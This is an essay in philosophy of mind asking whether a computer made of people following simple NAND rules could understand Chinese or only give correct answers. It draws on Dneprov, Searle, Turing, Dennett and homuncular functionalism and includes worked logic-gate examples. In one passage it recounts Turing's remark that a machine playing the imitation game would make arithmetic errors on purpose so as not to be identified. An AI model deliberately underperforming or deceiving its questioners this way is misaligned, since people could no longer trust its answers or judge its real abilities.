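# Can a Computer Made of Transistor-Like Homunculi Understand, or Only Give the Right Answers?

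## The question and the terms it needs

Since the middle of the twentieth century, philosophers and computer scientists have argued over whether a machine could understand anything, or could at best give the answers that an understanding person would give. One version of the question replaces the machine's electronic parts with people, who stand in rows in an enormous hall. Each has a card with a rule on it. One rule might be to pass a 1 forward if both people behind hand over a slip marked 1, and otherwise to pass a 0. Somebody outside converts a question in Chinese into a long string of 0s and 1s and feeds it in at the back. Slips travel through the hall for a very long time until a string comes out at the front. A clerk converts it back into characters, and they form a correct answer in Chinese. Nobody in the hall reads Chinese or knows that the slips had anything to do with a question.

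In 1961 the Soviet physicist Anatoly Mickevich, writing as A. Dneprov, described something close to this in a story called "The Game", which is available in English in hardproblem.ru's *A Russian Chinese Room story antedating Searle’s 1980 discussion* (2018). Fourteen hundred young mathematicians sit on the grass of a stadium and pass binary numbers to one another for about four hours. The narrator cuts each number he receives down to its first four digits and passes those on. The next day a professor tells them that they have translated a sentence from Portuguese, which none of them knows, into Russian. The last word came out as nonsense because a bored student had left early. The professor concludes that machines cannot think. One of the mathematicians objects that nobody ever credited a single neuron with thoughts either, which is a better argument than Mickevich allows. The professor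 responds with a joke about "machine superthoughts" hanging in the air, and the mathematician sits down.

Whether the hall's arrangement can account for the answers that come out of it is a separate question from whether it can account for understanding them. Hardly anyone in the debate denies that it can account for the answers, since enough people with the right cards and enough time could produce any answers an electronic computer could. The question about understanding remains open.

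### Content and grounds

Two pupils say that six eights are forty-eight. One has learnt the line by heart. The other can explain why it is true, by setting out six rows of eight counters or by adding one more eight to five eights, which are forty. Their answers would earn the same mark. But if the teacher then asks for six nines, which the class has not reached, the second pupil can work it out by adding one counter to each of the six rows, while the first has to wait until she is taught the next line of the table.

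The classmate has two things that the reciter may lack. He has the content, which means he knows that the words are about numbers of things and what they say about them. He also has the grounds, the reasons that make the answer right and that he can give for it. A pupil can have the content alone if she knows what six, eight and forty-eight are but takes the answer on the teacher's word. Having the grounds alone is harder to imagine, because it is not clear how anyone could see why an answer is right without grasping what it says. A similar case is the chess program that the British mathematician Alan Turing described in 1948 for a "paper machine", which is a person with written instructions. Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* points out that this person need not know that the strings he writes down are chess moves. He has an excellent reason for writing each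 string, because the instructions told him to, but that reason is not a ground for making the move.

Philosophers mostly study content and grounds in separate fields. Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding in Epistemology* leaves "linguistic understanding", our competence with words and their meanings, to the philosophy of language, and covers understanding why something is so and understanding a whole subject. Its stock example of failure is a student who memorises many facts from a textbook but understands very little. Memorising the reasons as well is not enough. Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) reports an example from the philosopher Alison Hills, in which someone accepts, because others say so, that it is right to give to charity because we owe help to the very needy. That person may still have only a dim sense of how the duty supports the giving.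 Hills also requires the ability to draw further inferences from the connection. By that standard, a pupil who has also learnt to recite "because five eights are forty" still understands less than the classmate.

Accounts of understanding differ on how much of this a machine would need before it counted as understanding. Understanding also comes in degrees, as John Searle readily grants. Searle is the Berkeley philosopher best known for the Chinese room, a thought experiment in which a man who knows no Chinese answers Chinese questions by following a rule book. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) says that he understands stories in English, French ones less well, German ones less well still, and Chinese ones not at all. His argument needs only clear cases of understanding and clear cases of no understanding, and he counts his adding machine among the latter.

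### Programs, symbols and meaning

A program is a list of instructions that fixes, step by step, what a machine does with the symbols in its store. Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, explained the idea by comparison with a human computer, a clerk who calculates on paper from a book of rules and may not depart from them. An electronic machine replaces the book with a table of instructions, kept in the same store as the data. Turing's sample instruction is the number 6809430217. The final 17 specifies the operation, here addition, and the other digits specify two places in the store. The machine adds the number at 6809 to the number at 4302 and puts the result back in 4302. Other instructions determine which instruction comes next, depending for instance on whether a certain place contains a 0, so a short list can repeat until some condition holds.

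The machine can add without any part of it knowing that 17 means addition, because its circuits respond to the digits as patterns. Philosophers in this debate use "syntax" for the shapes of symbols and the rules that act on shape alone. Searle's word is "formal", meaning that he can identify the symbols entirely by their shapes. Semantics is what symbols mean and what makes them true or false.

Turing distinguished two kinds of mistake a machine can make. It makes an "error of functioning" when a fault causes it to do something its design rules out. It makes an "error of conclusion" when it prints something false, such as "0 = 1", which can happen even when every part is working. But the printed marks are false only if they mean something. An inspector who looked only at shapes and rules could find every broken part, but never the falsehood. In Dneprov's stadium, the student who walked out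 caused an error of functioning. If everyone had stayed but the program's dictionary had given the wrong Russian word, the stadium would have worked faultlessly and the translation would still have been wrong.

The marks "0 = 1" are about numbers, and philosophers call this property of being about something intentionality. The term has no special connection with intending to do things. A desire for chocolate has intentionality, and so does a thought about Harry Potter, who does not exist. A road sign is about the town it points to, but only because people put it up and read it that way, so philosophers call its intentionality derived. Searle explains ordinary talk about machines similarly. He thinks people say that an automatic door "knows when to open" because tools are extensions of human purposes, and that the door itself knows nothing. The hall's answers have derived intentionality too.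 If an answer gives the price of rice, it is about rice for the person who reads it outside. The half of the question that concerns content is whether it is about rice for anyone or anything inside.

### Functionalism and strong AI

Functionalism is the view that a mental state is defined by its causal role, whatever material plays that role. It is often compared to the way anything that holds a door open is a doorstop, whether it is made of wood or iron. On a simple functionalist account, pain is the state that bodily damage typically causes and that in turn causes wincing, complaint and efforts to make it stop. Neurons play that role in human beings, but transistors might play it in something else, and so might people with slips. A functionalist about understanding therefore cannot deny that the hall understands merely because it consists of people. She can still deny it because the hall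 has the wrong internal organisation, or because nothing in it has ever interacted with rice.

A believer in strong AI cannot take that last option. Strong AI is Searle's name for the claim that running the right program is by itself enough for a mind, so that a suitably programmed computer literally understands and its program explains how humans understand. Searle had no objection to what he calls weak AI, which treats the computer as a tool for stating and testing hypotheses about the mind. Neither label is a measure of ability, and strong AI could be false even if a machine beat every human at every task. Searle's immediate target was the work of Roger Schank's group at Yale, whose programs answered questions about short restaurant stories. Given a story in which a man is served a burnt hamburger and storms out without paying, such a program could answer that he didn't eat it. Although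 this isn't stated in the story, the program could answer because it drew on stored information about restaurants. Some people took this for understanding.

### Turing's proposal

Turing hoped to avoid the question of what thinking is. He thought that settling "Can machines think?" by looking at how people use the words would amount to an opinion poll, so he replaced the question with a game. A man and a woman sit apart from an interrogator, who exchanges typed messages with them to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. Turing then gives the man's part to a machine and asks whether the interrogator will be wrong as often as before. Later in the paper, the machine's rival is a man. What people now call the Turing test is usually just a machine trying to pass for a human in conversation. Turing expected that in about fifty years an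 average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of making a correct identification after five minutes.

The game depends only on behavioural output, meaning what a system says or does, regardless of whether neurons, circuits or slips of paper produced it. The best output in the game need not be correct. In one of Turing's sample exchanges, the question is 34,957 plus 70,764, and the reply, after about thirty seconds, is 105,621, which is 100 too low. Turing may or may not have intended this error, but he says later that a machine programmed for the game would make arithmetical mistakes on purpose, because its accuracy would otherwise reveal it as a machine.

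Turing did think that questions could reveal understanding. He compared the game to a viva voce, an oral examination used to find out whether someone really understands a subject or has "learnt it parrot fashion". In his example, a machine has written a sonnet comparing someone to a summer's day, and the examiner asks whether a spring day would do as well. The machine replies that it would not scan, and that a winter's day would, but nobody wants to be compared to one. The examiner is asking for grounds, as the teacher did with the counters. Turing claims only that a critic who met answers this good and this sustained would probably stop calling them "an easy contrivance". He also allows that a machine might do badly at the game because it thinks quite differently from a person, so failure would prove little.

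The critic he had in mind, Geoffrey Jefferson, would not accept that a machine equalled a brain until it wrote a sonnet because of emotions it felt. Jefferson was asking for consciousness, which is a different concept from understanding, even if the two turn out to be closely connected. A state is conscious if it feels like something to be in it, whereas to understand is to grasp content, grounds or both. Feeling that you understand something is a poor guide to whether you do. Many people feel that they understand how a helicopter gets off the ground, but according to the psychologist Frank Keil they are often badly wrong. The philosopher of science Henk de Regt holds that the feeling is neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding.

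Some authors nevertheless link understanding to consciousness. In 1980 Searle wrote of understanding and intentionality; by 2010 he was describing the same thought experiment as a proof that running a program does not suffice for "consciousness or intentionality". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy comments that the original argument does not directly support the restatement, and that someone who rejects the link could accept that a program understands without being conscious, or that a robot has the consciousness of a dog but understands no language. Turing agreed that consciousness was mysterious but did not think anyone had to solve the mystery before answering his own question. So a person who feels certain that nothing in the hall experiences the Chinese conversation still needs the premise that understanding requires experience to conclude that nothing there understands it.

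### Homunculi and transistors

A homunculus (Latin for "little man") is a little person posited inside a mind or machine to do part of its work. Suppose someone explains sight by saying that the eyes project an image onto a screen in the brain, where a homunculus looks at it. This explanation assumes a smaller agent who can already see, and doesn't explain how he sees. A transistor, an electrically controlled switch, contributes to a capacity that it lacks. A few transistors make a logic gate, whose one output bit depends on its input bits under a simple rule, and a number of gates make a circuit that adds. No transistor in the circuit can add, so this explanation of addition doesn't rely on a part whose own ability to add is unexplained.

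The people in the hall are confusing because they look like homunculi but work like transistors. Each of them understands the rule on the card and much else, but anything they understand beyond the rule makes no difference to the slips, so a switch that followed the same rule would do as well. If every question went instead to one person in the hall who reads Chinese, the answers would come with her understanding, but nobody would have learnt what that understanding consists of. To find out, one would have to replace her with many people with cards, or with transistors, that together do whatever she did. The dispute is about whether the homunculus can be replaced by transistors in this way without losing the understanding.

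Searle and his opponents agree that parts that understand nothing can make up a whole that understands, so that is not the question here. A woman who reads Chinese has a brain made of neurons, none of which can read. Searle holds that brains have causal powers that produce understanding, and that a program does not give those powers to whatever runs it.

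## How people following simple rules can make up a computer

Everyone in the hall can work from the same card. Each person waits for two slips, then passes on a 0 if both are marked 1, and a 1 otherwise. Engineers call this rule NAND, short for "not and".

In most modern chips, four transistors do this job. A high voltage on a wire stands for 1 and a low voltage for 0. Two transistors conduct when their input is high. They sit one after the other between the output wire and the ground, so current gets through only if both inputs are high, and the output then drops to 0. The other two conduct when their input is low. They sit side by side between the output wire and the power supply, so either one can raise the output to 1. A person with a NAND card therefore does the work of four transistors. If each homunculus must do no more than one transistor does, four people opening and shutting hatches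 could replace her and produce the same slips.

### Adding with nine people

Nine people with NAND cards can add three binary digits, or bits, labelled A, B and C. Adding one column of a binary sum can require this, because the column has two digits and may have a 1 carried from the column to its right. The answer needs two bits, one to write down and one to carry, because 1 + 1 + 1 is three, which is 11 in binary.

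For that sum, an organiser gives persons 1 and 2 a 1 each for A, persons 1 and 3 a 1 each for B, and persons 5 and 7 a 1 each for C. Anyone whose answer goes to several people writes a copy for each.

| Person | Gets slips from | Slips received | Slip passed on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A and B | 1, 1 | 0 |
| 2 | A and person 1 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| 3 | B and person 1 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| 4 | persons 2 and 3 | 1, 1 | 0 |
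| 5 | person 4 and C | 0, 1 | 1 |
| 6 | persons 4 and 5 | 0, 1 | 1 |
| 7 | C and person 5 | 1, 1 | 0 |
| 8 | persons 6 and 7 | 1, 0 | 1 (digit to write down) |
| 9 | persons 1 and 5 | 0, 1 | 1 (digit to carry) |

The carried digit followed by the written digit makes 11, which matches the entry for 1 + 1 + 1 in a University of Maryland table of all eight possible sums. The seating plan is standard, and Deldsim's *Full Adder Using NAND Gates*, a step-by-step wiring exercise, connects nine electronic gates in the same way.

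It works because persons 1 to 4 together compare A and B, and person 4 passes on a 1 if A and B differ and a 0 if they match. Persons 5 to 8 do the same with person 4's slip and C, so person 8 passes on a 1 whenever the number of 1s among A, B and C is odd. Person 9 passes on a 1 if either person 1 or person 5 produces a 0. Person 1 produces a 0 only when A and B are both 1, and person 5 only when C is 1 and exactly one of A and B is 1. In either case there are at least two 1s to add, so there is a 1 to carry.

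An onlooker who follows this explanation can see why the answer is correct, but the nine people don't need to know why to produce it. Person 7 sees two 1s and writes a 0, and can't tell from those slips that the group is adding numbers.

To add longer numbers, the organiser seats one group of nine for each column, and each group passes its carry to the next. Adding two 32-bit numbers takes 288 people. NAND people can also do every other job of this kind. Someone who gets two copies of the same slip reverses it, turning a 1 into a 0 and a 0 into a 1. If she reverses another person's NAND answer, the two of them make an AND, which gives a 1 only for two 1s. If two people each reverse one slip and a third applies NAND to the results, the three make an OR, which gives a 1 if at least one of the original slips was a 1.

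A designer can use these to carry out any rule that assigns an output bit to each combination of input bits. For each combination that should produce a 1, she sets up a group of people that outputs 1 only for that combination, then joins the groups' outputs with ORs. This method always works, though it may take a huge number of people, and engineers know designs that need far fewer.

### Storing a bit

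Once the nine people finish a sum, it has no effect on the next one. A computer also has to store results for later. Two people with NAND cards can store one bit if each hands her answer to the other as an input.

Suppose two people, Ann and Beth, each have a slip from outside and the other's latest answer. Most of the time, both outside slips are 1s. If Ann's last answer was 1, Beth has two 1s and answers 0. Ann then has a 1 and a 0, so she answers 1 again, and they can go on like this indefinitely. If Ann's last answer was 0, Beth has a 1 and a 0 and answers 1. Ann then has two 1s, so she answers 0 again. The outside slips are the same in both cases, so Ann's answer depends on what happened earlier.

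To store a 1, the organiser briefly gives Ann a 0 from outside. With a 0, she has to answer 1, whatever Beth has given her. Beth now has two 1s and answers 0, and that 0 keeps Ann answering 1 after her outside slip has gone back to 1. To store a 0, the organiser does the same to Beth. Neither woman needs to remember anything. Ann could read out her latest slip if asked, but she wouldn't know it was a record of anything.

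Gates and memory are enough to run any program that a finite computer can run. At each tick of its clock, a computer follows a fixed rule to work out the new bits in its memory from the old bits and any input. People acting as NAND gates can carry out any such rule, and pairs like Ann and Beth can hold the bits. With enough people, and a drummer to keep time, the hall can go through the same sequence of states as the computer. The program is also stored as bits, so nobody has to change seats to run a different one.

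It matters that people follow their cards rather than merely produce the right slips. Suppose the nine adders had learnt the last column of the table by heart and recited it. They would give 11 for 1 + 1 + 1, but also for 0 + 0 + 0. *Computation and Consciousness*, by the philosopher Tim Maudlin (1989), sets out what a physical system needs to run a given program: enough distinguishable states, the ability to react to its symbols and change them, and enough structure that it would have done what the program requires if the symbols had been different. The adders who recite the column don't meet the last condition.

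Maudlin stresses that a system has to meet few other requirements to run a program. A mousetrap can be made of many things, but it must be able to hold a mouse, so a weak photon could never be one. Running a program requires no mechanical task of that kind, so people and slips of paper can do it.

### The transistor's job and the processor's job

A computer made of people can consist of just one person, as Turing's paper machine for chess did. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Turing had already written programs in English during the war for clerks who worked on German ciphers and did not need to know what the programs were for.

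The instructions can be very simple. In 1936 Turing had described an imaginary machine that looks at one square of an endless tape at a time. It can print or erase a symbol, move one square along, and change its internal state, which works like a dial with a few positions. One of his examples prints 0s and 1s alternately with a blank square after each, and its whole program has four lines. A person could carry it out on a strip of paper:

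- a: print 0, move right, go to b.
- b: move right, go to c.
- c: print 1, move right, go to d.
- d: move right, go to a.

Copeland (2004) remarks in *The Essential Turing* that machines this simple can compute anything that any computer on the market can. They can do more, since their tape never runs out. The hall, like any real computer, has limited memory.

So a person can play two different parts in a computer. In the hall, she does the job of a transistor (or of four), following one fixed rule and seeing only her two slips. The arrangement of the seats determines what the hall computes. In a paper machine, the person does the job of a processor, looking up each step in the rule book and handling every symbol. Searle gives himself this job in the Chinese room. In a thought experiment by the philosopher Ned Block, the population of China does something closer to the transistor's job, although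 each citizen replaces a neuron.

The players in the stadium come somewhere in between. In Dneprov's *The Game* (1961), many of them add their own number to the one they receive and use the result to choose a neighbour, a task that would take dozens of NAND people. Together the players make up a Ural, a Soviet computer of the time. The Georgian delegation serves as the memory that holds the program, the Ukrainians hold the rules of grammar, and the Russians hold the dictionary. In four hours they translate one sentence, which says that the greatest goals are achieved through minor but continuous effort, but its last word comes out as "ekkedt".

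The two jobs can lead to the same output, but they raise different questions about understanding. We can ask the person with the rule book whether he understands Chinese, and his "no" may seem to settle the question for the whole arrangement. Nobody in the hall has a comparable role, and each person could report only that she had no idea what was going on. An argument that depends on what one operator knows may therefore need further support before it applies to the hall.

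### How long it would take

The narrator of "The Game" has handled at least seventy numbers by the third hour. If everyone else was as busy, the people in the stadium took about 100,000 steps to translate one sentence.

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, needs far more calculation. It produces its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Calculating each token uses the model's parameters, which are numbers set during training. Each parameter typically takes part in about one multiplication and one addition, so a model with 70 billion parameters needs roughly 140 billion operations per token. One person doing one operation a minute without sleep would take about 266,000 years to produce a single token. The 1,400 young mathematicians would take about 190 years.

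If all 8 billion people on Earth took part and the work divided perfectly, a token would take 17.5 minutes, and a short answer of a hundred tokens would take about 29 hours. In practice it would take longer, because many operations need the results of earlier ones, and a large part of humanity would spend its time waiting for slips to arrive. These figures are also too low because they assume that each person does a processor's job. If each person followed a single NAND card instead, multiplying two sixteen-bit numbers by the schoolbook method would take well over two thousand people.

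### Whether speed matters

The American philosopher Daniel Dennett (1987), in *Fast Thinking*, argued that slowness of this sort makes a real difference. He supports strong AI, provided the program runs fast enough. He starts with creatures in a two-dimensional world, where the wires of a richly connected brain would have to cross. The signals could take turns at each crossing, like cars at traffic lights. A flat brain could therefore be as well connected as anyone liked, but it would be slow, and Dennett holds that speed is "of the essence" for intelligence. He says a creature that can't work out what is happening around it in time to fend for itself is not "practically intelligent", however complex it is.

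Only a mind's speed relative to the world counts in this argument. If everything that mattered in the universe happened a hundred times more slowly, a mind could slow down a hundredfold and lose nothing. Dennett then imagines two machines that run the same program, one of them built of beer cans and string and about a million times slower, so that a reaction that should take one second takes eleven and a half days. Both machines compute the same function, but only the fast one can guide a body through the real world, and he suggests that for this reason alone we might call it literally a mind.

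Humanity working with slips would be even slower. Dennett reports an estimate by the neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski that the brain performs about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second. If 8 billion people each performed one operation a minute, they would need 87 days to complete one second's worth of the brain's operations.

Maudlin disagrees. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, he holds that even extreme slowness does not rule out thinking or consciousness. The encyclopedia adds that Searle's claim was about understanding, which is different from being quick-witted. If we met aliens who processed information a thousand times faster than we do, we would not conclude that we had never understood our own languages. The psychologist Steven Pinker suspects that slowness mostly affects the people judging the case, who are used to understanding that happens quickly and so hesitate to recognise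 it in something that takes centuries.

Dennett's argument seems right about control but much weaker about understanding. The hall would be too slow to give today's price of rice before it went out of date, or to move a body out of the way of a falling rock. But a sentence of Portuguese means the same after four hours, and a pupil who needs a week to work out with counters why six eights are forty-eight still knows why at the end of it. Speed would matter to understanding itself if, as some theories hold, symbols get their content from a system's interactions with the things around it, because the hall could then be too slow for those interactions.

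### The same output

When the professor in Dneprov's story reads out the translation, somebody in the audience protests that you can't carry out a task unless you understand what you're doing. But the people in the stadium carried out the steps without understanding what they were doing. The professor also claims that, given much more time, his living machine could solve any mathematical or logical problem that an electronic computer could. With enough people and paper, he is right. So the hall could produce any answer that a computer could, however clever.

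The construction links the question of whether the hall understands to the question of whether the computer does, but it doesn't settle either one. If a computer understands Chinese simply because it runs a certain program, then the hall understands Chinese when it runs the same program. Anyone who is sure that the hall understands nothing must either say the same of the computer or find something besides the program that the computer has and the hall lacks, as Dennett does with speed. The professor reasons from the people to the machine and concludes that neither thinks. A believer in strong AI can accept the same link, reason from the machine to the people, and conclude that both do.

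Maudlin argues that no computational theory of consciousness can succeed, but he refuses to decide the matter by how ridiculous the hall seems. He admits he has an intuition that windmills and old beer cans could not be conscious, however cleverly somebody connected them, but he can't think of one reason to give it any weight. He cannot understand how pulses of water in pipes could produce a toothache, but he also cannot understand how impulses along neurons do.

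## How ever simpler parts can explain an intelligent whole

Positing a homunculus who watches a screen in the brain leaves sight unexplained and starts a regress. In *Reductionism ad absurdum*, Nizami (2017) says such a viewer would need eyes to watch the nerve impulses arrive, a memory to compare them with earlier ones, and therefore a brain, which would have to contain another viewer. If all seeing requires an inner viewer who sees, there must be infinitely many such viewers.

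The Oxford philosopher Gilbert Ryle found a similar regress in explanations of thinking. In *The Concept of Mind* (1949) he attacked what he called the intellectualist legend, the view that a person acts intelligently only if she first considers a suitable rule and then applies it. On this view, a chess player recalls a principle about protecting her king and then moves. But she could do this stupidly, by recalling a principle that doesn't suit the position. To choose a principle intelligently, she would first have to think intelligently about which one to choose, and that thinking would require earlier intelligent thinking, so she could never begin. Intelligence therefore can't always come from earlier intelligent thought. Ryle's argument still allows it to come from processes that aren't thought, and the later defenders of homunculi took that option.

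In 1971 the philosopher Anthony Kenny named this mistake the homunculus fallacy, and he found it even in writers who warned against it. Nizami recounts that Descartes warned against imagining a second pair of eyes inside the brain, and that the psychologist Richard Gregory gave his own warning in 1966. But Gregory also asked how information from the eyes gets into "the language of the brain". Kenny objected that brains don't speak a language. If they contained one, something inside would have to read it, and that reader would be another homunculus. Amélie Rorty replied that the homunculus was only a metaphor. It is a popular one. Nizami counts at least 22 uses of the word in six pages of *Spikes* (1997), a book about how neurons encode information.

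The neuroscientist Maxwell Bennett and the philosopher Peter Hacker made a different charge in 2003, which would stand even if there were no regress. According to Figdor's *The Fallacy of the Homuncular Fallacy*, they think that psychological words lose their meaning when scientists apply them to parts of a creature. On this view, "the hippocampus remembers the route" is nonsense rather than false, so no experiment could support it. This charge is easier to answer than the regress, because a scientist can specify the reduced sense in which she is using "remembers". Dennett answered along these lines in 2007, saying that brain parts have only "hemi-demi-semi-proto-quasi-pseudo" versions of what people have.

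### Less at every level

The psychologist Fred Attneave had already defended homunculi in 1961. He argued that the regress starts only if we make the homunculus do everything. Suppose that reading aloud takes four jobs: finding edges, recognising letters, recognising words and pronouncing them. If some mechanism outside the homunculus finds the edges, he has three jobs left. A smaller homunculus inside him could do two of those, and a still smaller one inside that could do just one. The series ends as long as each homunculus does some job that the next one doesn't.

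In 1968, Jerry Fodor gave a deliberately silly example in which a man can tie his shoes because a little man inside him follows a rule book for tying shoes. But according to Figdor, Fodor also saw a respectable use for the little man, as a "representative pro tem" for a set of instructions. A psychologist can leave him in the theory while she works out the instructions, then take him out once none of them refers to a psychological process that still needs explaining.

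Dennett turned this into a general method in *Brainstorms* (1978), and he quotes the main passage in *Competition in the brain* (2008). A programmer who wants a computer to understand questions in English first divides the job among fairly clever homunculi, which are subsystems that evaluate, remember, discriminate and oversee. She keeps dividing these into smaller and less clever homunculi until they only have to add and subtract, or pick the larger of two numbers, and a machine can replace them. Dennett called this "discharging" the homunculi, and philosophers call the general view homuncular functionalism. William Lycan, another defender, wrote in 1991 that homunculi are useful as long as their jobs don't "simply parrot" the ability they are supposed to explain.

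The regress therefore ends if each level has less of the ability than the level above and the last level has none. Both conditions are necessary. If each homunculus were half as clever as the one before, the series would never end, because halving never reaches zero. The theorist must also show how the arrangement of parts at each level does the job of the level above, because a mere heap of unintelligent transistors doesn't explain intelligence. The nine people with NAND cards meet all of these requirements for addition.

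### Six times eight

In *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, his 1990 address to the American Philosophical Association, Searle illustrates the method before attacking it. A computer multiplies six by eight and gets forty-eight. Someone asks how it does this, and then how it does each step in the explanation.

| Level | What the homunculi here can do | Their part in 6 × 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Top | Multiply | Give 48 |
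| Second | Add, but not multiply | Start with 6 and add 6 seven times |
| Third | Convert decimal numbers to binary | Turn 6 into 110 |
| Fourth | Follow rules for binary symbols | Combine 110 and 110 to get 1100 |
| Bottom | Write or erase a single 0 or 1 | Make one mark at a time |

The first of the seven additions is 110 plus 110. The right-hand column has two 0s and gives 0. The next has two 1s, so it gives 0 and carries 1. The third has two 1s and the carried 1, so it gives 1 and carries 1. The result is 1100, or twelve. Six more additions produce 110000, or forty-eight. Since that number has six binary digits, six groups of nine NAND people could do all the additions, with others to keep the running total and count to seven.

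Another machine might multiply six by eight differently. Multiplying a binary number by eight means writing three 0s after it, so a machine with a rule for this could turn 110 into 110000 in one step. Both machines would print 48, so to choose between the two explanations, one has to look at how the machine gets its answer.

The breakdown explains why the first machine gets six eights right, and why it would also get six nines right, unlike the pupil who had learnt her line by heart. But it doesn't imply that the machine knows, as its designer does, why repeated addition gives the right answer. The machine couldn't give the teacher a reason if asked for one.

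A homuncular functionalist would respond by adding the missing ability. She could design a machine that also explained the answer with rows of counters, and then break that ability down in the same way. She could do the same with any further test of understanding, provided somebody could describe it as a task. Dennett starts with a computer that can "understand questions in English", so he treats understanding as a job that a designer can divide up. The method can in principle explain understanding if it is a large collection of such jobs, but no further division will explain it if it also requires something that isn't a job, such as the words being about rice for the machine itself. We can't use the method to settle which view is right, because it only explains how a system performs a task that has already been described.

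### Whether a stupid homunculus is still a homunculus

Nizami thinks that Attneave and Dennett both fail to get rid of the homunculus. He argues that a homunculus can, by definition, do whatever its host can, so reducing its abilities only changes the meaning of the word. That is true, but it is a weak objection, because Attneave and Dennett propose replacing the homunculus with something less capable. Nizami also points out that homunculi are supposed to be inside one another, whereas neurons can't be. He compares Dennett's scheme to an army division, in which officers command smaller and smaller units but aren't inside one another, and he doubts that a chain of command can replace nested viewers. But a chain of command seems to be all that Dennett needs, since the nine adders sit side by side and can still do something together that none of them has to do alone.

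Nizami has a better argument about the last level. Dennett's stupidest homunculi only have to say yes or no when asked, but that is making a decision, which is something whole people do. The philosopher Joseph Margolis had made a related point against *Brainstorms* in 1980. He argued that we still describe the components as handling information however small and simple we make them, and that nobody had shown how to get from such components to ones that handle none.

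There is an answer to this for arithmetic. People may say that a transistor decides whether to let current through, but saying that it conducts when its input voltage is high leaves nothing out. The wiring then explains why the voltages correspond to the sums. Margolis could accept this and still ask for a similar account of a thought about the price of rice. The 6 × 8 example doesn't provide one, because a machine can get its sums right whether or not any of its states are about numbers. Homuncular functionalists expect the method that works for arithmetic to work for thoughts as well.

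Nizami prefers to say that deciding, comparing and interpreting emerge from the activity of enormous numbers of neurons. It isn't clear that this is an alternative to explaining them by simpler parts. He uses a classification by Jochen Fromm in which a simple case of emergence is the pressure of a gas, which physicists explain by the motion of molecules. At the other end are properties of a whole that nobody could reduce to its parts, even in principle. If understanding is one of these, its emergence from neurons has no explanation.

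Figdor, by contrast, thinks it isn't a fallacy to explain what a whole does by parts that do the same kind of thing, and that scientists can do without homunculi. A piano string, for example, vibrates partly because its molecules vibrate, and a machine lifts boxes with the help of an engine whose camshaft lifts valve covers. Nobody calls these explanations circular, and Figdor sees no reason why explanations of memory or decision-making should be different.

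Her main example is the drift-diffusion model, which the psychologist Roger Ratcliff proposed in 1978. In a typical experiment, students press a key to report whether a blurred picture shows a house or a face. According to the model, they accumulate evidence until it reaches a threshold and then respond. The model's equations capture how people make more mistakes when told to hurry and take longer when told to be accurate. Researchers have since used the same model to study decisions in fruit flies. Figdor argues that equations like these give scientists an objective test of whether something has an ability, as the equations for angular momentum do for rotation. If groups of neurons passed the test, she would count that as a discovery, and she thinks philosophers should not reject it on the grounds that parts must be stupider than the whole.

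This seems right as far as the rule goes, since a level can share an ability with the level above and still be part of a good explanation. But Figdor agrees that such an explanation is incomplete until someone shows how the parts exercise that ability, so her view is closer to Dennett's than it sounds. If an account of the hall relied on one person who reads Chinese, she might call it incomplete, whereas Kenny would call it fallacious. Figdor also admits that the words people use to interpret the equations may not mean the same thing when the model moves from students to flies. If a fly's choices fit the curve, it trades speed against accuracy in a familiar way, but the fit doesn't show whether it grasps what its evidence is evidence for.

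### Clerks and competitors

Dennett came to think that he had chosen the wrong sort of homunculus. He had changed his mind about homunculi before. In Big Think's *When Daniel Dennett Changes His Mind*, he said that his first book had claimed that replacing the little man with a committee only made matters worse. He later decided that the committee was progress, since each member did only part of the job.

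Dennett (1989), in *Mother Nature versus the Walking Encyclopedia*, still defended a pyramid of homunculi but had doubts about how tidy it was. He distinguished two ways of building one. A designer with foresight defines each post and then fills it, like a university appointing deans and teaching assistants. Evolution has no foresight, so he expected it to use whatever parts were available. He illustrated the result with artificial neural networks, which are made of many simple connected units. A researcher may find a unit that looks like the symbol for dogs because it is on whenever the subject is dogs. If she disables it, the network will still recognise dogs almost as well. If she instead disables the units that seemed to be mere noise, the network stops working. So even if a designer could divide a network's job neatly, the network's parts may not correspond to those divisions.

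In 2008 Dennett revised his view of neurons. He still thought the passage from *Brainstorms* basically right, but he regretted the words "committee" and "machine". A computer supplies power to all its circuits, however badly they do their jobs. He now thought that neurons have to compete for the energy and raw materials they need, and that the winners are the cells that gain influence in their networks. He said that he had stopped the regress of homunculi "at least one step too early".

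Dennett returned to the idea in a 2013 talk for Edge, *The Normal Well-Tempered Mind*, where he still called the brain a computer, though one very unlike a laptop. The forum post *Dennett on the selfish neuron etc* quotes a passage from the talk about people who wear blindfolds for eight weeks, during which their visual cortex begins to adapt to reading Braille by touch. Dennett proposed that we think of neurons as "micro-agents" and ask what they get out of taking on such work, and he answered that they are unemployed.

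This revision does not imply that the parts understand anything. Dennett calls neurons robots and remarks that if single neurons are conscious then so is athlete's foot. A neuron needs energy, but the molecules it is made of need nothing, so the regress still ends, one level further down. The revision matters more for the comparison between brains and the hall. The people in the hall have needs, but the cards prevent those needs from affecting the slips, and in this respect the hall is like a computer and unlike the brain as Dennett describes it. He suspected that this difference is the source of the common feeling that a computer could never care about anything. He did not conclude, however, that brains do something other than compute. A program could include competition among its parts, and people with NAND cards could run that program too.

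### The reader who stays outside

Searle objects to the whole method by attacking its bottom level, where its defenders thought the problem was solved. The last homunculi deal only in 0s and 1s, but Searle argues that nothing is a 0 or a 1 unless someone treats it as one. He takes an example from Ned Block in which 4 volts counts as a 1 and 7 volts as a 0. The voltages are physical, but counting them as 1s and 0s is a convention, and the engineer could have chosen the reverse.

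What the nine adders compute can depend on the convention for reading their slips, even though the ink stays the same. Suppose an observer reads every 1 as a 0 and every 0 as a 1. Each person then follows a different rule, known as NOR, which gives a 1 only for two 0s, but the group still adds correctly. If he instead reverses only the two final slips, the group gives 00 for 1 + 1 + 1, so on that reading it doesn't add.

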